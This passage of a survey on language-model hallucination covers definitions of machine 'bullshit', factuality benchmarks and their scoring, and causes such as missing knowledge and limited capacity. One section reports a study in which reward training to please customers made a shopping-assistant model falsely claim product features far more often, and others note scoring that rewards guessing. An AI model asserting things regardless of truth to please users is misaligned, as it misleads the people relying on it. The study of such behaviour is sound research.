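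Hicks and colleagues proposed "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which involves only the indifference. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind whether or not it has a mind, because without intentions it does not intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have come from being designed to produce convincing rather than accurate text.

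Fisher (2024) found a gap in the first half of this argument. If a program has no mental states, it isn't a speaker, just as the wind isn't when it seems to whisper "shhh" in the trees, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore redefined bullshitting for machines as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

By that definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher prompted ChatGPT about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it replied with a detailed story that included photographers. In November, it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. It looked to Fisher as if ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two conversations are weak evidence for that, since the October answer could have been an unlucky sample, or post-training could have made denials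 more likely.

The second half of the argument, which infers indifference from the design, has attracted more criticism. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the one that makes the sentence true. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from a model's pretraining on token prediction that it does nothing but predict tokens. Anyone who infers this overlooks post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Neither point proves that models track truth well, but both mean that researchers have to examine trained models to find out.

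Researchers report that signals inside models differ between true and false statements, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to whether statements are true. However, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) found that existing methods of reading these signals did not work as lie detectors. It also rejected several arguments that models cannot have beliefs, although Hicks and colleagues cite it when they argue that ChatGPT has no beliefs to share. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) concluded that models have robust internal representations but left open whether they have stable dispositions to act.

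*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends the word "bullshit" without assuming that models have minds. It argues that any process that rewards assertions for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, produces bullshit. By that definition, the label may fit training on people's preferences, since a fluent falsehood can please a rater. It fits much less well when a program checks the answers and rewards only correct ones.

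Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference. For each of many statements, they recorded the probability p that a model assigned to the statement being true in a multiple-choice question, and whether the model asserted (y = 1) or denied (y = 0) the statement in a free-form response. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y.

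Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, the index is 0.84. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it found probable would also score near zero, because the index measures indifference to the truth and this model's assertions would still depend on what it found probable.

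Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after reinforcement learning aimed at pleasing the customer. When Llama 3 8B had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product did 20.9 percent of the time before this training and 84.5 percent after. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it.

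That result supports a narrower claim than Hicks and colleagues make. If training can make a model more indifferent to truth, indifference is a matter of degree and doesn't follow from token prediction alone. However, the models were small even for 2025, and the reward was designed to favor pleasing answers. The model's "belief" in the index is also just its answer to a differently worded question.

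### Why a definition does not give the cause

Every definition in the table compares a finished sentence with a document, a body of text or the world. The answer 1891 is therefore a hallucination whether it came from missing knowledge, failed recall or guessing.

Bang and colleagues come closest to classifying errors by cause when they don't count answers copied from faulty training text as hallucinations. But their extrinsic category combines the remaining causes. They say it reflects both a model's limits in absorbing its training data and its failure to recognise what it doesn't know. The first could be missing knowledge, and the second is guessing.

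Checking the training text more closely helps only partly. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark, HALoGEN, that sorts hallucinations by whether the incorrect fact appeared in the pretraining data. Finding the incorrect fact there suggests that the model copied it, but finding the correct one shows only that the model had a chance to store it.

Liu and colleagues also try to exclude some causes of error by saying that hallucination should mean an incorrect internal picture of the world. They list separately the errors of a model that may represent its own uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident. Yet their formula checks only whether a claim in the output is false, so it counts both kinds of error as hallucinations. Applying the narrower definition would require evidence from inside the model or from its answers to other questions.

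The Bullshit Index is an attempt to get such evidence. Liang and colleagues call errors that match the model's measured belief "honest-mistake" hallucinations and errors made regardless of it "bullshit" hallucinations. But the index is a correlation over many statements, so it can't classify a single wrong answer. And both missing knowledge and failed recall can lead to an honest mistake.

For the same reason, a drop in hallucinations doesn't show that a model knows more. Liu and colleagues imagine a program that has to submit a web form, but its internal picture of the page is missing the "Submit" button. If the program is well calibrated, it can report that it is unsure how to finish, which avoids a hallucination but leaves the form unsent. A model can likewise stop hallucinating about the Ostrey bridge by answering "I don't know", which doesn't change whether its weights contain the year.

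## How factual errors are counted

A closed-book test scores a model in four steps. The test's designers choose the questions and decide the correct, or "gold", answer to each. A grader, usually another language model, then compares each response with the gold answer, and a formula combines the grades. A different choice at any step can change a score by several points or reverse the ranking of two models.

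### Choosing the questions

Test designers look for questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions on subjects that people commonly have misconceptions about, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. The larger models may have learned the misconceptions more thoroughly from the web.

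TruthfulQA therefore mostly caught falsehoods copied from training text, which Bang and colleagues would not count as hallucinations. It also accepted "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness without answering anything. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the older tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that they score too close to the top for the test to separate them.

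Newer tests mostly ask for obscure facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, so the question writers asked "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when". They also saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

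Because of that filter, a SimpleQA score doesn't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary questions. The filter could also have produced a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues checked this by testing four of Anthropic's models. The best got 28.9 percent right, compared with 38.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used a stricter filter to build Google's FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 closed-book questions on subjects that interest many users. They kept a question only if five models with downloadable weights all got it wrong. They also required every answer to appear in Wikipedia, so that the fact was probably in the training data of any model on the leaderboard.

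### Fixing the gold answers

For SimpleQA, a second person answered each question without seeing the writer's answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. To estimate how many faults remained, they had a third person answer 1,000 of the surviving questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the researchers checked all 56 by hand. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases, the third person's answer was incomplete in 7, and it contradicted that person's own source in 6.

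In the other 28 cases, the question itself was faulty, so the researchers estimated the test's error rate at about 3 percent. Some questions were ambiguous, some had answers on which reputable sources disagreed, and others had two right answers. For instance, the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015.

A 3 percent rate of faulty questions matters more as models make fewer errors. GPT-4o got about 61 percent of SimpleQA wrong, so faulty questions could explain at most a twentieth of its errors. If a model got only 12 percent wrong on a test with the same rate of faulty questions, they could explain up to a quarter of its errors.

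### Grading the responses

SimpleQA's grader is a ChatGPT model that reads the question, the gold answer and the response, then marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades.

Hedged answers are harder to grade than plain ones. Under the rules of SimpleQA Verified, the revised version of the test, answers about the invented Ostrey bridge, which opened in 1887, would get these grades:

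| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Most people would say 1887, but I would have to check." | Correct |
| "It may have been 1889. Please confirm this elsewhere." | Incorrect |
| "Either 1887 or 1889. I'm not sure which." | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted |

The rule about naming two years stops a model from listing several guesses and getting credit if one is right. But the grader counts a cautious wrong answer the same as a confident one, so the score includes some errors that a reader would have known to check and that many definitions of hallucination would exclude.

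Haas and colleagues ran the original grader ten times on each response at a high temperature to find out where it was unreliable, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The grader was inconsistent about approximate numbers and about claims that the information does not exist. For example, the gold answer to a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader rejected a response of 8,333, but the revised test accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

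### Combining the grades

Wei and colleagues combine two percentages: how many of all the questions the model got right, and how many of those it attempted. Their F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, the formula simplifies to:

F = 2C / (N + A)

One more guess adds 1 to A and, if it has probability p of being right, adds 2p on average to the numerator. It therefore raises the expected score whenever p is more than about half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4 percent, so guessing would have raised its expected score on any question it had more than about a 19 percent chance of getting right.

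Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing. They describe an alternative that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong one. Guessing then pays only if p is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 50 percent for k = 1 and 90 percent for k = 9. Applying k = 1 to two of the models they tested reverses their order:

| SimpleQA result (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
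|---|---|---|
| Right | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| Wrong | 60.8 | 36.1 |
| Not attempted | 1.0 | 35.0 |
| F-score | 38.4 | 35.0 |
| Right minus wrong | −22.6 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o gave more correct answers, though it may not have known more, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far fewer false statements. Which model is better depends on how much a false statement harms the user, and the choice of k sets the penalty for that harm. Plain accuracy has no such penalty, which is central to Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests encourage guessing.

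Wei and colleagues also used SimpleQA to measure calibration. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. They then asked each question 100 times at temperature 1. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its likelihood of being correct, so frequency was a better guide to accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

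### What repairing a test does to the scores

Besides wrong gold answers, SimpleQA had too many similar questions. Haas and colleagues found 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and almost a third of the answers in the whole test were dates. They cut the test to 1,000 questions in stages and recorded the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each stage.

| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score (%) |
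|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| After keeping one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| After dropping near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| After dropping questions from sites that restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| After balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After resolving conflicts between sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting ranges for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
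| After dropping the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Resolving conflicts and accepting ranges raised the score by 4.4 points without any change to the model. Dropping the easiest questions then removed most of that gain, so average scores on the new test are about the same as on the old one despite the corrections.

Haas and colleagues discarded 145 of 1,218 questions because of conflicting sources or ambiguity. That is 12 percent, four times OpenAI's estimate of the fault rate. They may have applied a stricter standard, but their earlier selection of questions probably contributed too. At several earlier stages, they had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong. This favors questions with wrong gold answers, because even a model that knows the fact is marked wrong on them.

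### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which uses a language model to split a biography into short claims and check each against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's biographies scored 58 percent. For example, the sentence "The Ostrey bridge, a railway bridge, opened in 1889" contains two claims. If Wikipedia supports the claim that it is a railway bridge but not the date, the sentence scores 50 percent.

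A model can raise that percentage by writing only a few safe sentences. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published SAFE, which checks each claim with Google searches, along with a score that also rewards making more supported claims. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of claims that are supported) and recall (supported claims divided by K, capped at 1), where K is a chosen number of supported claims that a reader would want. With K = 64, a response with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.63 and a score of 0.70. A response with five supported claims and no errors scores 0.14.

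SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE on 76, so human judgment is evidently an unreliable standard for long answers too.

The FACTS suite of December 2025 includes closed-book questions, a test with web search, and two tests of longer answers. The first of these two, from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a model write a long response based on a document. The second, FACTS Multimodal, asks about pictures. People listed facts for each picture and marked the essential ones, and a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing.

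One response described a mural by Kay Rosen and covered all four essential facts, but it failed because it placed the artist's signature in white inside the mural, when the signature is in black below it. This way of counting is strict, since one slip in a long description counts as much as naming the wrong artist.

Grading is also much less reliable here than on short answers. Human raters agreed with only 63 percent of the contradictions that the automatic judge of FACTS Multimodal flagged, and the judge missed about a fifth of the contradictions that the raters found. A difference of a few points between two models on this test could easily come from the judge's errors.

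| FACTS accuracy, December 2025 (%) | Document | Pictures | Closed-book | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

These models are a year old, but the table shows why a single "factuality" score can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on closed-book questions but 5 points lower on staying faithful to a document. The suite's overall score averages the four columns, so it mixes errors about the world with errors about a document the user supplied.

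By late 2026, some tests applied the same idea to professional work. The company Harvey and the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed one with 120 private legal tasks, in which three judges check each piece of work against the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, according to the list of tests on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

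### AA-Omniscience

The most detailed current scores for closed-book errors come from AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis runs on models from many laboratories. The first version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case (the answer is Faulkner).

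A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy. This makes the test easy to extend, but Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's wording could favour OpenAI's models. Models answer without search or other tools. They are instructed that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so guessing goes against their instructions.

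The grader uses four grades. Besides correct, incorrect and not attempted, an answer can be partially correct if it is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the gold answer is 24.8. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and not-attempted answers, the three main measures are:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

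Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues' net score, the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and runs from −100 to 100. A model gets 0 if it has as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it refuses every question. At the launch in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above 0, so a program that refused every question would have ranked fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

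Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. More parameters seem to help a model store or produce facts, but not to abstain when it lacks the answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 on 27 October 2026. It has 3,000 questions in the same six domains. The company dropped the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. It also changed the grader from a Gemini model to GPT-5.6 Luna. The company warns against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones, and most models score lower on the new version.

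On version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8 percent.

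### Why the measures rank models differently

The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.2 must have got about 79 − 67 = 12 percent of the questions wrong. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 21 percent, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57 percent. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be from about 51 to 63 percent.

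A rate of 57 percent does not mean that more than half the model's answers are false. It means that when the model did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained or answered partially. Two invented models show how much the choice of denominator matters:

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
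| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 67 | 57% |
| Invented cautious model | 500 | 20 | 480 | 48 | 4% |
| Invented small model | 50 | 76 | 874 | −3 | 8% |

The cautious model makes a sixth as many false statements as Claude Fable 5.2 but leaves almost half the questions unanswered. The small model has a far lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2, but it rarely answers, and when it does, it is wrong more often than right.

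Learning more answers can also raise the hallucination rate. Suppose the cautious model learns the answers to 300 questions on which it used to abstain. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 500 to 200, so its hallucination rate rises from 4 to 10 percent.

Actual models can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26 percent, but its accuracy was 16 percent, which means it answered about 22 percent of the questions incorrectly. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination.

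Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 but guessed more. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent and the hallucination rate from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 percent of all questions. Right and wrong answers therefore both rose by 1.8 points, leaving the net score at about 43. The trade-off was better for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that it gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent.

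Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined or admitted ignorance, but the formula also counts wrong answers to questions the model was right to attempt. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 60 percent sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions. If it answers them all, it gets about 600 right and 400 wrong, for a net score of 20. If it abstains on them all, it scores 0, so answering is the better choice under the test's scoring. Yet its hallucination rate is then 100 percent, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right.

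The net score and the hallucination rate therefore reward different behaviour, and neither replaces the raw percentages. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model ability, with accuracy given twice the weight.

### Leaked questions and web search

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training text. A model trained on them stores those facts, but its score overstates how well it would do on similar, untested facts. Test designers therefore keep some questions private. Half of the FACTS closed-book questions are private, and the data-science platform Kaggle runs every model itself.

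Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991, and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If those questions had leaked into training data, the models should have scored higher on them. This is good evidence that a leak hadn't inflated the scores at launch, but it can't rule out later training on the public set, so the comparison will need repeating as new models come out.

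When a model can search the web, a test of factual knowledge mostly measures whether it can look something up. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools got almost everything right on SimpleQA Verified, on which no model had scored above 56 percent without them.

Cheng and colleagues wrote harder questions for the search part of FACTS. To answer one, a model must find the month of 2017 in which the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified only by its number in a database. All the models used the same search engine. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8 percent right and about 12 percent wrong, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 73.2 percent right and about 10 percent wrong because it abstained more. Search reduces errors but doesn't remove the trade-off between answering and abstaining.

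### Errors in ordinary use

Most people don't ask chatbots obscure trivia questions, so laboratories also estimate error rates on the kinds of requests they actually receive. For the GPT-5 system card, a safety report from August 2025, OpenAI tested models with web access on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, also with web access, then listed and checked the factual claims in each response. GPT-5 with thinking made at least one major factual error in 4.8 percent of responses, compared with 22 percent for the earlier o3.

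On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at high effort got about 49 percent of the questions wrong. This is compatible with the figure in OpenAI's system card, which comes from ordinary prompts with web access, whereas AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen for difficulty and gives no web access. The card also reports a "hallucination rate" of 4.5 percent, meaning the share of factual claims that contain an error. The 81 percent that Artificial Analysis reported under the same name is a different fraction, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

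For the estimate of errors in ordinary use, people who checked the claims independently agreed with OpenAI's grader about 75 percent of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The 4.8 percent figure is less certain than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which is probably reliable because the same grader judged both models and the gap is large.

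### The same grade for different causes

FACTS Parametric comes closest to controlling for what a model could have learned, because every answer appears in Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro still failed on almost a quarter of the questions, but its score doesn't show whether it lacked the facts or failed to recall them.

AA-Omniscience is somewhat more informative because it separates wrong answers from abstentions. But the 12 percent that Claude Fable 5.2 got wrong could be mostly facts it lacks or mostly facts it has stored, and abstentions are just as ambiguous. Distinguishing the two requires several questions about the same fact, which the WikiProfile benchmark by Calderon and colleagues includes.

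## The case that the model lacks the fact

The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is that the model never learned the fact in training. The training text may mention the fact too rarely or not at all, or the model may have too few weights to store everything in the text. Rewording the question can't help in this case, and the model can get the answer right only by luck or by inferring it from other facts.

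### Accuracy on rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in two large collections. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, their program counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, whether or not they state where he was born. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something useful.

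Even this rough count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent of questions right when they had about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when they had about 10,000. To check whether questions about obscure subjects were harder in general, the researchers compared the models with people who had the background text in front of them. The people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

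Kandpal and colleagues then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. This removed about 30 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original text. On questions that had only a few, both models did badly and the deletion made little difference.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a subject's Wikipedia page views as an easier measure of how often the web discusses it. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film. The best version of GPT-3 got about 35 percent right overall but only 19 percent on the 4,000 least popular subjects.

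GPT-3 may have stored even fewer than 19 percent of these long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text. Some answers are easy to guess. When asked which country something was in, the models did well whether or not the subject was popular, probably because they could guess the answer from the name. When asked for a colour, they often answered "red".

Those models are obsolete, and current ones can answer far more obscure questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at the author's university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from more than one year.

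### Why unseen facts lead to errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for pretrained models, whereas the frequency studies don't predict how many errors a model should make. The minimum applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from the rest of its training text. These include most people's birthdays but not sums.

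The derivation starts with the training text alone. Suppose the text contains n statements of arbitrary facts, all drawn from the same source. The share of those statements that appear exactly once is an estimate of the probability that the next true statement from that source will be one the text doesn't contain. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, known as the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953.

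To see why this works, remove one of the n statements at random. The other n − 1 don't contain it only if it appeared once, so the chance that it is new to them equals the share of statements that appear once (singletons). In symbols, if fact i has probability p_i of being the next one stated, then:

Expected singleton share = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Expected probability that the next fact is unseen = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

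For large n these are almost equal.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, giving those of 100 famous people eight times each and those of 200 other people once each. The singletons, or birthdays mentioned only once, make up 20 percent of the mentions, even though they belong to two-thirds of the people. About 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source should therefore give birthdays that the text doesn't contain.

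A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20 percent of its probability to birthday statements that are not in its training text. But it has no information about which date is right for an unseen person, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If it generates 1,000 birthday statements, about 200 will be new and nearly all of those will be false. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would avoid these errors, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to new birthday statements, which occur about a fifth of the time.

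Kalai and Vempala's formal result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With 1,000 mentions of birthdays and 95 percent confidence, the last two terms add up to more than 20 percent, which leaves no guarantee. The example illustrates the argument, but the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for much larger texts and for facts with many more possible falsehoods.

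The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, that the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source, and that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others and that the model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". The extended result is a special case of a broader theorem about distinguishing valid statements from invalid ones.

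The assumption that matters most for chatbots is calibration. Post-training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated, so the theorem does not mean that every chatbot has to hallucinate. A model could memorise all 200 singletons and still make errors at the same rate, because the number of singletons only indicates how many other facts are missing from the text. The errors the theorem describes are therefore clear cases of missing knowledge.

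Kalai and Vempala also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate no higher than the singleton share, so the minimum can't be raised in general. They find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to make errors on facts that appear several times in the training data. Titles of books and articles usually appear several times, because authors and libraries list them in many places. The theorem therefore doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity might be responsible.

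In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the theorem. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Errors rose more slowly than singletons, which the theorem allows because miscalibration also increased.

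They also deliberately made models overconfident about some facts by repeating as few as 5 percent of the training examples. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40 percent, which is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows a less calibrated model to make fewer errors.

### How much the weights can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured models' storage capacity by training them from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each birth date combined one of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years. That gives 67,200 possibilities, so storing one date exactly takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights had to contain.

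Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At the higher rate, a birth date takes up about eight parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. They estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

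But this was under ideal conditions. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text and each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less of the useful information. Starting the useful text with a special token, much as a web page might start with its site's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model can therefore fail to store a fact because of the other text in its training data, even if it would otherwise have had room for it.

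If these rates hold for much larger models, Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, could store 405 billion bits at the lower rate. Dividing by 20 to allow for useless text leaves about 20 billion bits, still more than the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. Size alone would then be a poor explanation for why such a model gets a fact from Wikipedia wrong. Size could still matter for larger collections, since Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a huge database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

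A model with too little room can also store a fact imprecisely. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate the minimum error this causes. They imagine N questions, each with K equally likely answers and no pattern connecting them. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions but has only B bits in which to store them. Its error rate E on all N questions then satisfies:

E ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

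The first term is the share of facts the learner has seen, multiplied by the lowest error rate it can achieve on them with B/M bits each. The second is the share it has not seen, multiplied by the chance that a random guess is wrong. To find δ*, Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from information theory for the number of bits per fact needed to keep the error rate down to D:

R(D) = log₂ K + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) − D log₂(K − 1)

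δ*(r) is the smallest D for which R(D) is no more than r.

In one of their cases, there are 5,000 questions with 10 possible answers each, and the learner sees 500 facts and has 160 bits. Storing an answer exactly takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so there is room for only 48 exact answers. Spread over all 500, the memory provides 0.32 bits per fact, and solving R(D) = 0.32 gives D = 0.653. The minimum error rate is therefore:

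0.1 × 0.653 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.065 + 0.810 = 0.875

The learner gets at least 87.5 percent of the questions wrong on average. Most of these errors are on facts it never saw, but it also gets wrong about 327 of the 500 facts it saw. If it instead stored 48 facts exactly and guessed the rest, it would get about 407 of the 500 wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real models by teaching them made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They kept Qwen3-8B's original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, whose size they controlled with a setting called the rank. The table shows the error rates on facts the model had been taught. Random guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

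| Facts taught | Rank 4 (% wrong) | Rank 16 (% wrong) | Rank 64 (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

Errors increased with the number of facts, but the increase came later when more weights were trainable. This is good evidence that a model can see a fact many times in training and still fail to learn it. However, the rank is only a rough stand-in for B, and brief extra training like this may store facts less efficiently than pretraining.

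A related experiment makes it harder to separate missing knowledge from failed recall. After learning 2,048 facts, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 5.2 percent wrong when asked directly but 19.6 percent wrong when the question was paraphrased. So for at least 14 percent of the facts, it answered the direct question correctly but not the paraphrased one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to imprecise storage, but under the definitions used here these are recall failures.

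### Teaching a model new facts after pretraining

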